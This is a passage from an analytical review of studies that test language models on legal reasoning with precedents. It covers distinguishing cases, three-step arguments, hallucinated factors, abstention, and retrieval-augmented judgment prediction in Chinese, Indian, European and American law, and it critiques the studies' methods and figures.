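The third task uses exact match, which lowers scores sharply when an answer involves several judgements. If an answer involves n distinctions and the model judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the expected score is pⁿ. Accuracy on the second task is a rough estimate of p.

The study does not report how many distinctions a typical instance has, but the one pair it discusses from the third task has four. Drawing factors at random would produce between three and four distinctions on average, though the generator also built in opportunities for blocking and downplaying. Two cases with four factors each can produce at most eight distinctions. The next table uses four and eight.

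| Model | Predicted with four distinctions | Predicted with eight | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72% | 52% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 29% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 38% | 15% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 35% | 12% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 3% | 11% |

For the bottom three models, the actual score lies between the two predictions. These models may have been no worse at judging each distinction in the third task than in the second, and the "collapse" may come entirely from the scoring. Four distinctions would be almost enough to explain Qwen3's drop from 79% to 34%.

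GPT-5, however, scored less than half of what even eight distinctions would predict. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored below both predictions, but its gap is smaller, and sampling error could explain it if most instances had close to eight distinctions.

Errors within one instance are unlikely to be fully independent, which probably makes GPT-5's result harder to explain. Suppose the precedent's plaintiff took security measures and won, while the new plaintiff took none. A lawyer would call this one difference, but it produces two distinctions, F6 and F19. A model that misjudges one will probably misjudge the other. When errors occur together, the same number of errors affects fewer instances, so the predicted score should be higher than 72%.

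The researchers' explanation is that GPT-5 can judge a single distinction but loses track when it has to judge several. The pairs in the third task may also have been harder, because the generator tailored its cases to each task. Another possibility is that GPT-5 interpreted one of the rules differently from the solver. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b scored within two points of one another on the third task, although their scores on the second were up to 15 points apart. This pattern could be due to chance or to a misunderstanding that the three models shared and that affected most of the pairs.

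An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by asking GPT-5 about each distinction in the third task's pairs in a separate prompt. If the combined answers were right about 70% of the time, the difficulty would be handling several distinctions at once. If they were still right only about 23% of the time, the pairs would contain something that GPT-5 consistently got wrong or interpreted differently from the solver.

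### Three versions of the rules

A misunderstanding is plausible because the paper's prompts, formal definitions and worked example each give a different version of the rules for emphasising and downplaying. The account above follows the prompts, since those are what the models read.

The formal definitions cover only distinctions that favour the plaintiff and appear in the precedent but not in the new case, so readers have to adapt them to other distinctions. They also do not require the distinction to give effective support. If an opposing factor blocks a distinction on every concern, it is insignificant under the prompts but may still be significant under the formal definitions.

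The prompts require a substitute to be in the case that lacks the distinction, but the worked example requires it to be in the new case, even when the new case is the one with the distinction. This makes no difference to the F19 pair, because neither case has another factor that supports the plaintiff.

But suppose the new employee had also signed a non-competition agreement (F13), which Bench-Capon counts as evidence of a confidential relationship. F13 and F21 are both significant under the prompts, because the precedent has nothing like either of them, but neither is significant under the worked example, because each is a substitute for the other. Under the worked example, then, the new plaintiff would lose its only significant distinction by gaining a second good argument, which makes no legal sense.

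The solver probably did not work this way. When Zhang and colleagues explain one of gpt-oss-120b's mistakes, they look for the substitute in the other case, as in the prompts, so the worked example may contain an error. If the examples in the models' prompts had the same error, the models may have done worse because of it. Publishing the solver's answer for each distinction would let others check.

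### Where the answer key and a lawyer might disagree

The gpt-oss-120b mistake also raises doubts about the rules. The defendant had won the precedent. In the new case, the two companies' products were identical (F18), and gpt-oss-120b classified this distinction as significant. It did not account for the defendant's use of invasive techniques (F22) in the precedent. In the hierarchy, F18 and F22 both support the claim that the defendant used improper means, so F22 is a substitute for F18, and the model's answer was wrong under the rules.

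However, identical products are also evidence that the defendant used the plaintiff's information, and the precedent had no factor supporting that claim. Zhang and colleagues note that liability typically requires use or disclosure. A plaintiff's lawyer could reasonably argue that the earlier defendant may have snooped but there was no evidence that it used what it found, whereas here the two products are the same. Under the rules, this argument fails because the precedent has a substitute on a separate issue.

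On the same pair, the thinking version of Qwen3 got another distinction right, at least according to the rules. The plaintiff in the precedent had revealed its information in a public forum (F27), while the new plaintiff had done so only in negotiations with the defendant (F1). Qwen3 concluded that F27 was not significant, because F1 also counts against the plaintiff's efforts to maintain secrecy.

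Most plaintiffs' lawyers would argue that disclosure in negotiations differs from public disclosure. Once information is public, nobody needs to steal it, but information that one company told another in negotiations may still be unknown to everyone else. Bench-Capon also treats public disclosure as more powerful than ordinary disclosure to outsiders. In his tree, security measures can outweigh ordinary disclosure but not public disclosure.

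A model would lose marks for answering these questions as a good lawyer might. That is fair, since the prompt spelled out the rules to follow, but it makes the score poor evidence of the model's legal judgement. The researchers could ask trade secret lawyers to label a sample of the pairs without seeing the solver's answers. If the lawyers often disagreed with the solver, a low score would be less worrying.

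### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang and colleagues report that models "consistently" used more reasoning tokens on wrong answers than on right ones. They suggest that the models overthink difficult problems or get caught in loops. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens.

| Model | One distinction, right | One distinction, wrong | All significant, right | All significant, wrong |
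|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,081 | 4,456 | 6,126 | 7,355 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,977 | 2,951 | 7,371 | 6,896 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 9,246 | 10,872 | 15,393 | 16,134 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,568 | 1,865 | 3,607 | 4,077 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5,088 | 5,250 | 15,263 | 15,290 |

The models did not consistently use more tokens on wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer on them in both tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash used only 27 more on the third task, a difference of 0.2%. Its reported average for all answers to that task, 15,262 tokens, is lower than its separate averages for right and wrong answers. That is impossible if the two groups include every answer, so the 27-token gap means very little.

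GPT-5 shows the largest difference, using 45% more tokens on wrong answers than on correct ones in the second task. But it got only 20 of those 253 instances wrong, so a few very long answers could account for much of the gap.

Even if models consistently reasoned for longer when they answered incorrectly, that would not show that long reasoning causes mistakes. Some pairs of cases have more distinctions and more paths to check, so they take longer and leave more room for error. To test for overthinking, researchers could ask a model the same question many times and compare its long and short attempts, or set different limits on the length of its reasoning.

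Some evidence conflicts with the idea that the models think too much. In the Korean tests described in the previous section, GPT-5 did much better with more reasoning. In the distinguishing study, the thinking version of Qwen3 did far better than the version that answers directly, and it had the best score on the third task while using the most tokens. Zhang and colleagues also compare its repetitive but careful reasoning with the quicker reasoning in which gpt-oss-120b missed F22, and suggest that complex rules may call for more deliberation, though this comparison covers only one pair of cases.

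Comparisons between models are even less informative about the effect of extra reasoning, because the models differ in too many other ways. On the third task, Gemini 2.5 Flash used almost as many tokens as Qwen3 but scored a third as high, while gpt-oss-120b used about a quarter as many tokens as Flash and scored twice as high as Flash. The researchers set gpt-oss-120b to a medium level of reasoning, so it might have scored higher with more reasoning.

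### From lists of factors to real cases

Real cases are harder than lists of factors in that someone has to find the factors first, but they may be easier to follow because a story gives the facts meaning. A model that can't keep track of codes such as C122 and I110 might still recognize that a published formula is no longer secret.

Zhang and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that the same weakness may exist in narrative cases but be harder to see, because a model can adapt an argument from its training data or a search. Good performance on familiar disputes could therefore hide an inability to work through a new one.

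This is possible, and it would matter to a lawyer with an unusual case. But the study has no narrative cases, so it gives no direct evidence of masking. Lawyers also rely on arguments they have seen before, and using them well is part of legal skill. Researchers could test the claim by writing the same pairs as both lists and stories, with some set in an invented area of law that no model has seen. If models did well on the familiar stories but failed on the lists and the unfamiliar stories, that would support the masking explanation. If they failed only on the lists, the difficulty would probably lie in the symbolic format. Zhang and Ashley's generated passages could provide some of the material for the familiar stories.

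Demir and Canbaz use real decisions, and "distinguished" is one of their labels, but the court has already drawn the distinction and the model only has to recognise it. Evaluators could build a harder test from opinions like these by removing the court's discussion of the precedent, giving the model the facts of both cases and asking which differences justify a different result. The answer key could start with the court's own reason. But a court that has found one sufficient difference need not look for others, so lawyers would still have to judge any different answer on its merits.

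## Writing arguments from competing precedents

A lawyer who distinguishes the other side's precedent usually then cites a more favourable one, which the other side tries to distinguish in turn. HYPO's arguments follow this pattern, in which the plaintiff cites a precedent, the defendant distinguishes it and cites a counterexample, and the plaintiff distinguishes the counterexample. Researchers call this a three-ply argument and now use it to test language models.

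### The three steps

The table shows an invented dispute with two precedents.

| Factor | New case | Precedent A (plaintiff won) | Precedent B (defendant won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: plaintiff revealed the information in negotiations | Yes | No | Yes |
| F6: plaintiff took security measures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F18: the two products were identical | No | Yes | No |
| F21: defendant knew the information was confidential | Yes | No | No |
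| F24: the information was available from public sources | No | No | Yes |
| F26: defendant used deception | No | Yes | No |

The argument might run as follows:

1. The plaintiff cites A, in which a plaintiff who had also taken security measures won.
2. The defendant answers that A involved deception and identical products, which this case does not, and that this plaintiff revealed its information in negotiations. The defendant then cites B, in which the plaintiff had done the same and lost despite its security measures.
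3. The plaintiff replies that the information in B was available from public sources, and that this defendant, unlike the one in B, knew the information was confidential.

CATO kept this structure. As Bench-Capon describes it, the defendant's counterexample has to be at least as "on point" as the plaintiff's precedent, which roughly means that it has at least as much in common with the new case. B qualifies because it shares F1 and F6 with the new case, while A shares only F6.

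Ashley (2026), in *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, calls templates like this argument schemes. He thinks the older programs built on them are out of date, but the schemes can still be useful as instructions to a language model. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues describe a pilot in which Gray, Zhang and Ashley gave models such instructions and had people evaluate the results. The models could write coherent arguments in the three steps, but they sometimes cited facts that were not in the cases or ignored instructions. Zhang, Gray and colleagues then automated the evaluation to measure these problems in more models.

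### Scoring an argument by its factors

In the automated study, a model reads the factors of a new case and two precedents, which together make up a triple, and writes all three steps. GPT-4.1 then reads the argument and lists the factors that it attributes to each case. Zhang and colleagues calculate three scores:

Hallucination accuracy = 1 − (invented factors / factors in the three cases)

Factor recall = correctly cited factors / factors in the three cases

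Abstention ratio = correct abstentions / triples in which the model should abstain

A factor counts as invented if the argument attributes it to a case that lacks it, even if one of the other two cases has it. A factor that appears in two cases counts twice.

The cases in the table have three factors each, nine in total. Suppose a model's argument cites seven of these correctly but leaves out the identical products in A (F18) and the public sources in B (F24). It also wrongly claims that the defendant in A knew the information was confidential (F21). The argument's hallucination accuracy is 1 − 1/9 = 88.9%, and its factor recall is 7/9 = 77.8%.

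The two omissions count equally, but a lawyer would care much more about F24. Without it, the plaintiff loses what is probably its best answer to B. A drop of 11 points also understates the harm of the invented factor, which makes A look closer to the new case than it is.

Leaving factors out doesn't reduce hallucination accuracy, so an empty response would score 100%. Perfect recall isn't necessarily the goal, because a model could follow the scheme exactly and still score below 100%. For example, if A had also contained a factor favouring the defendant that was missing from the new case, the scheme would not have required either side to mention it.

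### Results for eight models

Zhang and colleagues generated 30 triples for each of three conditions, with about 12 factors per case. In the arguable condition, each side had a suitable precedent, and the plaintiff's came first. In the reordered condition, the defendant's came first, and the models had to work out which precedent each side should cite. In the last condition, the new case shared no factors with either precedent. The prompt told the models to write a set phrase and stop in such cases.

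The table gives hallucination accuracy and recall in per cent. The last column is the number of triples, out of 30, in which the model correctly abstained.

| Model | Accuracy, arguable | Accuracy, reordered | Accuracy, no shared factors | Recall, arguable | Recall, reordered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.64 | 97.36 | 99.16 | 85.22 | 76.61 | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.95 | 96.79 | 88.42 | 42.47 | 49.55 | 0 |
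| Llama 3 70B | 96.36 | 97.83 | 91.55 | 77.51 | 74.62 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.39 | 93.53 | 84.91 | 64.63 | 61.42 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.96 | 98.15 | 94.35 | 53.95 | 51.40 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 96.45 | 97.21 | 86.69 | 69.47 | 63.77 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91.38 | 90.26 | 88.94 | 72.61 | 69.58 | 7 |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | 91.73 | 90.83 | 90.08 | 61.40 | 52.51 | 17 |

Every model scored above 90% for accuracy in the first two conditions, which Zhang and colleagues describe as high. But a triple had about 36 factors, so each invented factor lowered the score by less than three points. GPT-4o's 99.64% works out at roughly one invented factor in every eight arguments. The DeepSeek model's 91.38% means about three in each short argument, which would be a serious failing in a lawyer's work.

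Omissions were far more common. GPT-4o-mini left out more than half of the factors, and even GPT-4o left out about 15% in the easiest condition. In one argument, Llama 3 8B omitted F7 (a former employee brought development materials along). This factor favoured the plaintiff and was present in both the new case and the precedent.

The length of the lists probably explains much of this. The models that don't reason before answering also had to fit their whole argument into 500 tokens. *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (Zhang and Ashley, 2025) later used cases with only four to six factors. When a single model wrote the whole argument, GPT-4o-mini's recall was 77% and Llama 4 Maverick's was 93%, compared with 42% and 54% in the first study.

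It is hard to tell from these scores whether the models coped with the reordered precedents. Neither score measures which side cited which case, so a model could get full marks even if it had the plaintiff rely on a precedent that the defendant won.

### When the cases share no factors

Five of the eight models abstained in fewer than a quarter of the triples that called for it, and three never did. Most of the factors they cited were still real. A model can copy factors from the prompt accurately without finding any connection between the cases. In one failure, GPT-4o argued that the defendant's invasive techniques (F22) and deception (F26) supported the plaintiff. Both factors were in the new case, but they gave no reason to follow the precedent.

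Other failures did involve false claims. The DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if the cases had no common factors, then argued that F6 and F21 were in both the new case and the first precedent. This example and the scores contradict Zhang and colleagues' statement that the arguments produced in error contained no invented or misattributed factors. Llama 3 8B never abstained, and its accuracy of 84.91% implies about five false factors in each argument.

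The researchers conclude that most models cannot reliably recognise when the task is impossible. The models certainly failed to follow the instruction. But two cases with no factors in common can still support an argument, as the study's own illustration shows:

| Case | Factors | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| New case | F6: plaintiff took security measures; F22: defendant used invasive techniques | Undecided |
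| First precedent | F1: plaintiff revealed the information in negotiations; F27: plaintiff revealed it in a public forum | Plaintiff |

The earlier plaintiff won with two factors against it and none in its favour. The new plaintiff has two factors in its favour and none against it, so its case is stronger in every respect. Under the result model from the first section, the precedent forces a win for the new plaintiff. It would be a serious mistake for a lawyer not to cite the precedent because the cases share no factors.

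The triples in the test are more complex than the illustration, but they can be unrealistic. With only 26 factors available, a new case with 12 leaves 14 for the precedents. If each precedent also has 12, the two must share at least 10. Few lawyers will ever see two precedents that similar where the plaintiff won one and the defendant won the other.

### Adding models that check the draft

In their 2025 study, Zhang and Ashley tried to reduce these errors by giving several copies of a model different roles. One copy drafts a step of the argument. A second, the Factor Analyst, compares the draft with the factors in the prompt, looks for invented factors and can stop the argument if it has no proper basis. A third, the Argument Polisher, suggests improvements to the draft's style and use of the facts. The first copy then revises the draft if necessary, and the other two check it again.

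This study tested four models on 90 triples in each of three conditions. Two resembled conditions in the earlier study, one with suitable precedents and one with no shared factors. In the third, called mismatched, each side's intended precedent had favored the opposing side, and the models were supposed to abstain. The table compares the study's method, called reflective, with a single model that writes everything in one go. All figures are percentages.

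| Model and method | Recall, arguable | Accuracy, no shared factors | Abstained, mismatched | Abstained, no shared factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single | 87.47 | 87.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, reflective | 90.30 | 94.63 | 73.33 | 13.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini, single | 76.60 | 78.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reflective | 88.58 | 91.72 | 92.22 | 26.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, single | 93.29 | 93.69 | 0.00 | 5.56 |
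| Llama 4 Maverick, reflective | 94.18 | 96.47 | 87.78 | 87.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout, single | 90.02 | 90.99 | 1.11 | 0.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout, reflective | 96.51 | 98.14 | 92.22 | 42.22 |

The reflective method clearly increased abstention, especially in the mismatched condition. Telling a single model to abstain when it had no basis for an argument had a much smaller effect, raising the rate to at most 18%. The reflective method seems to have rarely abstained wrongly. An argument that stopped before citing anything would have a recall of zero, so Scout's recall would have been well below 96.51% if this had happened often.

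The gains in recall came partly from splitting the work between the two sides. Zhang and Ashley also tested a version in which one copy of the model wrote the plaintiff's arguments and another wrote the defendant's, without a step to check the drafts. This version's recall was within one point of the reflective method's for every model except GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o abstained far less often here than in the earlier study, which is puzzling. In the earlier study, it abstained in 26 of 30 triples with no shared factors, working alone and with much longer lists to compare. Here it abstained in none of 90 when working alone and in only 12 with the reflective method. The prompts differed, so abstention may depend heavily on their wording. A future study could usefully test whether the earlier prompt works as well as the extra checks.

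The checks also need many more calls to the model. A single model needs one call, while the reflective method needs between 9 and 18 for a complete argument, with three for each step if the draft is acceptable and six if it needs revision. If the cases are already lists of factors, ordinary code can check for shared factors before any model starts writing, so checking by model makes more sense for real judicial opinions.

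A lawyer might disagree that the mismatched triples leave nothing to argue, as with the triples that share no factors. In Zhang and Ashley's illustration, the defendant in the new case had agreed not to disclose the information (F4). One precedent also had F4, but the defendant won, so the new defendant could cite it to show that such an agreement does not guarantee a win for the plaintiff. The diagram of the argument scheme in the earlier study includes a counterexample of this kind, in which the defendant won despite three factors favouring the plaintiff.

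*Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026) adapts the three steps for prediction, with models playing the plaintiff, the defendant and a judge. A later section covers how these arguments affect the judge's decision.

### Arguments about real American cases

Lawyers in real disputes have to find the facts and precedents themselves. *ArgAssist* (2026) writes arguments for both parties in insurance disputes. Its developers found that adding statutes and earlier cases brought its arguments closer to those lawyers had made in court. This suggests that the added material was relevant, though lawyers' arguments vary in quality.

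Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025), in *COURTREASONER*, had legal professionals grade arguments written by five systems. They took 50 American court opinions and gave the systems the facts, a legal question and a side to support. The systems then found their own precedents and wrote the reasoning section. They included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini in their "deep research" modes, which search the web and write long reports. Another system searched a collection of 6.7 million case documents.

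Lawyers and paralegals graded 292 outputs from 0 to 4 on three criteria: whether the cited cases were relevant, whether the model identified all the conditions of the rule it took from each case, and whether the conclusions followed from the law and the facts. A model might miss a condition by, for example, citing the trust case from the first section but omitting that its holding covers only recipients who paid nothing.

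Han and colleagues report that more than 60% of the outputs contained invalid arguments and more than 53% contained irrelevant citations. These figures are less serious than they sound, because one bad citation may be enough for a long output to count, and Gemini's outputs averaged about 5,000 words. When GPT-4o argued for the side that had won, it scored 3 or 4 for relevance on 96% of its outputs. The next table gives its average scores.

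| Task | Relevant citations | Conditions of the rule | Valid argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for the winning side | 3.33 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
| Same, without the most important fact | 3.00 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Same, without the least important fact | 3.13 | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| Argue for the losing side | 2.42 | 2.17 | 2.25 |

Han and colleagues removed facts to test whether the models could build a new argument, and conclude that the models became less reliable without the key facts. But GPT-4o did almost as badly without the least important fact as without the most important one, so the loss of key facts probably doesn't explain most of the drop. In these tests, the researchers also used the prompts to ban the model from citing the original opinion, because they were concerned that it could find the opinion online and copy its reasoning. The drop may show how much GPT-4o had benefited from doing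 so.

Copying could also explain part of the gap between the winning and losing sides, since an opinion mostly supports the side that won. The losing side may also have had the weaker case. There is less evidence for the gap than the paper's stated sample of 50 outputs per side suggests, because the published averages and percentages fit 24 outputs for the winning side and 12 for the losing side. If those counts are right, two scores of zero on each criterion account for about half of the gap.

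GPT-4o also sorted the experts' written comments into types of error. The most common were factual errors and uncited quotations, at 24% each, followed by circular reasoning at 20%. Misquotations made up 8% and wrong citations 4%. The factual errors include misstated holdings, so the low figure for wrong citations doesn't mean that the models usually used precedents correctly.

In a case about the city of Sioux Falls, GPT-4o correctly stated that South Dakota law treats gross negligence and wilful or wanton misconduct as the same, but it cited no case. A court would expect a citation, and without one a reader cannot easily check the claim. In *Visser v. Auto Alley*, OpenAI's o3 argued about whether a judgment was enforceable, but that question was not properly before the court. The parties had agreed to the judgment, and the court held that such judgments cannot be appealed.

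Two graders gave the same score 67% to 92% of the time, depending on the system and the criterion, and generally agreed least about the argument's validity. The models are also no longer current.

### Comparison with the European Court of Human Rights

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, the August 2026 study whose graders agreed so little, tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, using 30 recent judgments on freedom of expression. The Court assesses these cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

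GPT-5.4 received the facts and domestic law of each case, and had to write an assessment and predict whether the Court had found a violation. One prompt gave only basic instructions, another explained the four steps, and a third used steps that the model had drawn from the Court's official guide. Three senior law students compared the assessments with the Court's own for 22 of the cases.

| Prompt | Steps present | Comprehensiveness (out of 5) | Correct predictions |
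|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
| Steps written by an expert | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Steps drawn from the guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |

The model evidently knew the four-step test, since it covered nearly all the steps without being told about them. The researchers describe its reasoning as complete in structure but shallow in substance. The students' scores were more favourable, though lowest for the fourth step, where the Court weighs the reasons for and against the restriction.

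Predicting a violation every time would have been right in 77% of the cases, so the predictions give little evidence of legal skill. Assessments with correct predictions were hardly more comprehensive (4.27 on average) than those with wrong ones (4.20). In the printed version of the expert's prompt, the last step is reversed, so that the model should predict a violation if the interference was necessary. If the prompt GPT-5.4 received contained this reversal, the model apparently didn't follow it, because its predictions with this prompt differed from those with each of the other prompts in at most one case.

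The problems are easier to see in *Tergek v. Türkiye*, where a prison had withheld letters containing internet printouts. The prisoner said the printouts were about physiotherapy exercises and a course he was taking. GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the interference was unlawful, but moved on to the later steps without deciding the point. It also gave weight to a Turkish judge's ruling for the prisoner, although the Constitutional Court had since rejected his complaint. This is much like relying on a precedent without checking what higher courts have done.

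The Court found no violation. It accepted that printouts are riskier than published books because someone could hide messages in them, and that staff could not reasonably be expected to check large numbers of pages. The model missed this practical point. But it was also at a disadvantage on lawfulness, because the Court had seen submissions showing that the parties did not dispute it, and the model had not.

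Across the cases, the researchers found the same vague conclusions, reliance on domestic courts and shallow weighing of reasons. GPT-5.4 also cited more facts than necessary, referring to about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13. All the paragraphs it cited existed, and they included more than 80% of the paragraphs that the Court had relied on and that were available to the model.

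The study is much less informative about precedents. The prompt listed the cases that the Court had cited, but only by application number, so the model had to recall what each one held. The automatic scores cover its references to the facts but not to precedents, so a model could cite the wrong case for a sensible sentence without lowering its scores. To catch this, graders would have to open each cited judgment and check whether it supports the sentence, as the American study's graders were asked to do.

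## Deciding new cases with precedents supplied in the prompt

A developer can search a collection of decided cases and put the most relevant ones in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to rely on its memory of precedents. This is called retrieval-augmented prompting. The precedents might help the model decide as a court would. But if the prompt includes their outcomes, the model can also copy those without comparing any facts, and a higher score alone doesn't rule this out.

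### Building the prompt

These systems first convert the new case into a form they can use to search for precedents. *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to sort the facts of Chinese criminal cases into the defendant's motive, the conduct, and circumstances that affect the sentence, such as surrendering to the police. Other systems use a summary of the case or a list of its factors.

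The second step is the search. *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) ranks each past case p against a summary S of the new one by combining two scores:

Score(S, p) = α × BM25(S, p) + (1 − α) × Sim(S, p)

BM25 is a standard measure of shared words that gives more weight to rare ones, and Sim compares embeddings. The developer sets α between 0, where the search uses only embeddings, and 1, where it uses only shared words. BM25 has no upper limit but Sim cannot exceed 1, so unless the developer rescales the scores, BM25 can outweigh Sim even when α is small.

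The cases most similar to a new one may all have ended the same way. To give the model different outcomes to compare, Wu and colleagues choose one precedent for each plausible answer. If the charge might be theft, fraud or robbery, the prompt includes the most similar case of each. But this hides how common each outcome is among similar cases. The prompt would include one case of each charge even if nine of the ten most similar cases were thefts.

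The developer must then decide how many cases to supply and how much of each. *CBR-RAG* (Wiratunga, Abeyratne and colleagues, 2024) tested both choices on questions about Australian law. Its collection had 2,084 entries, each with a question and answer written by GPT-4 and a supporting passage from a legal document. Mistral 7B answered 32 new questions with no entries, and with one or three entries supplied either in full or as the supporting passage alone.

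Its answers had an average similarity to the expected answers of 0.897 without any entries and 0.914 with three complete entries from the best search method, a gain of 2%. Complete entries did better than passages in four of six comparisons, and three entries did better than a single entry in four of six, so neither had a clear advantage. Similarity is also a poor measure of legal answers, because "the search was lawful" and "the search was unlawful" have similar embeddings. The test was also easier than applying a precedent to new facts, because Mistral had written each question from two entries in the collection, so a successful search returned the text behind the expected answer.

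Researchers also choose whether to show the precedents' outcomes. Hiding them lets researchers test whether the facts alone affect the model's answer, though a lawyer would find a precedent of little use without its outcome. The outcome is difficult to hide when the prompt includes the full opinion, because the court's reasoning usually reveals it.

The last step is to ask for a decision. The model can read all the precedents in one prompt and give a single answer, or it can assess each precedent separately and a program can combine the results.

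### Predicting real judgments

Wu and colleagues had language models predict the article of the criminal code, the charge and the range of the prison term in each case. BERT, a small language model that they trained on past judgments, proposed three candidates for each prediction. A search of 4,000 past cases found one precedent per candidate, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 then chose among the candidates. The table shows the accuracy on new cases from 2022, which were too recent to be in text-davinci-003's training data.

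| System | Law article | Charge | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 82.62% | 80.50% | 36.80% |
| Full system | 94.18% | 94.18% | 43.52% |
| Without precedents | 54.65% | 83.48% | 35.81% |
| Without candidates | 45.34% | 42.32% | 32.55% |
| Search using the original facts | 88.13% | 87.67% | 36.27% |
| Model also explains its answer | 90.70% | 80.70% | 35.35% |

The precedents raised accuracy by 40 points for the law article, 11 for the charge and 8 for the prison term. On an older collection of cases, the gains were 2, 10 and 16 points. The results for the reduced systems all match whole numbers of cases out of 430 for the new cases and 294 for the old ones. Wu and colleagues therefore probably ran these comparisons on small samples, but most of the gains are too large to be due to chance.

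In one case, a defendant rented cars and sold them. BERT predicted contract fraud, perhaps because the facts mentioned a contract. After comparing the precedents, the full system correctly chose ordinary fraud, since the contract was only a means of getting the cars.

But the largest gain probably arose because the precedents explained the law articles, and had little to do with comparing cases. Without precedents, the system did far worse on law articles than BERT alone, so text-davinci-003 must often have rejected BERT's first choice when it was correct. The candidates were article numbers, which mean little to a model that has not memorised the code. A precedent shows what kind of conduct an article covers, and Wu and colleagues describe it as a supplementary explanation of the label. They could have tested this by supplying the text of each article instead of a precedent. If accuracy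 had risen just as much, that would have shown that the model needed a definition more than an example to reason from.

India is a better place to test precedents because its courts follow the common law. *NyayaRAG* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) used judgments of the Supreme Court of India to test whether Llama 3.1 8B could predict if the Court had rejected an appeal or allowed at least part of it. In one set, each case had a single outcome, and the other set included cases in which several appeals had ended differently. Legal experts rated the model's explanations from 1 to 10, and the table shows their ratings for the set of single-outcome cases.

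| Material in the prompt | Accuracy, single outcome | Accuracy, with mixed outcomes | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 51.13% | 53.71% | 4.5 |
| Facts, statutes and precedents | 50.58% | 52.57% | 3.9 |
| Case summary | 62.27% | 53.10% | 5.2 |
| Summary and precedents | 61.73% | 57.53% | 4.6 |
| Summary and statutes | 67.07% | 60.36% | 5.5 |
| Summary, statutes and precedents | 64.71% | 65.86% | 5.4 |

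Nigam and colleagues conclude that adding legal knowledge significantly improves both the predictions and the explanations. The table supports this for statutes added to the summaries, but not for precedents. Adding precedents to the summaries lowered accuracy slightly in the first set and raised it by four or five points in the second, and the experts' ratings fell in every comparison.

The first two rows are closest to a court's position before it decides. With only the facts, the model did little better than a coin toss, and adding both statutes and precedents made it slightly worse. The drop could be due to chance, since even a test on all of the roughly 4,900 cases in each set would have a margin of error of more than one point. Still, there is no sign of a gain, even with precedents that the Court itself had cited, which a lawyer preparing an appeal would not have a list of.

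The other rows are weaker evidence about prediction, because the summaries may contain the answer. Nigam and colleagues had another model write the summaries and asked it to include the Court's ruling and a conclusion. If it did, the model being tested only had to read the result, which makes 62% surprisingly low.

Another test included in the prompt the three past cases most similar to the new one, whether or not the Court had cited them. Nigam and colleagues report that these gave the best F1 score for cases with a single outcome. But the accuracy, precision and recall for similar cases are the same as those for cited precedents with the two sets swapped, so at least one pair of results is probably a copying error. Comparisons based on F1 are also unreliable, because several other F1 scores are about two-thirds of the accuracy, as they would be if the software had averaged in an empty third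 category.

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 and may have handled long prompts poorly. A larger model might make better use of the same precedents.

### Past decisions compared with written rules

Moderators of online forums follow unwritten rules as well as written ones. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether past decisions would guide a model better than the written rules did. The task resembles that of a court with a vague statute and a series of cases that apply it.

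In one task, GPT-4 Turbo predicted whether moderators of three Reddit forums had kept or removed a comment. In another, it predicted how toxic two groups of people would find a post, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each new item, a search found the 15 most similar past items. The model received these one at a time, with their outcomes, and judged whether each was a precedent for the new item. A program then derived the decision from the outcomes of the accepted precedents.

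This method was 21 to 33 percentage points more accurate than giving the model the written rules in four of the five groups. In the fifth, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, the gain was 11 points and could have been due to chance. Accuracy generally stopped rising after a certain number of retrieved cases, which varied by group. Three were enough for one of the toxicity groups and five for a forum about the coronavirus, while accuracy on a forum about games was still rising at ten.

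The precedents may have helped mainly by supplying information that the rules lacked. A forum's past decisions show how strictly its moderators enforce a rule, and past toxicity ratings show what a group means by a 3 out of 5. An American lawyer would benefit in the same way from seeing how a judge has applied a vague standard. The experiment doesn't show that precedents would help if the rules were already clear.

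Chen and Zhang also ran the test with people, and the results suggest that how precedents are combined matters. When a program derived the decision from the precedents people had accepted, accuracy was 16 to 23 points higher than with written rules in the same four groups. When people saw the same past cases but made the final decision themselves, they did not do significantly better than with the rules in any of these groups. The pattern was reversed in the fifth group, where people improved by 20 points when they made the final decision.

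People evidently did not always follow the precedents they had accepted. GPT-4 Turbo might have done the same, but Chen and Zhang could not test this because the 15 cases did not fit into one prompt. Many newer models could accept all 15 in one prompt.

### Comparing cases or copying outcomes

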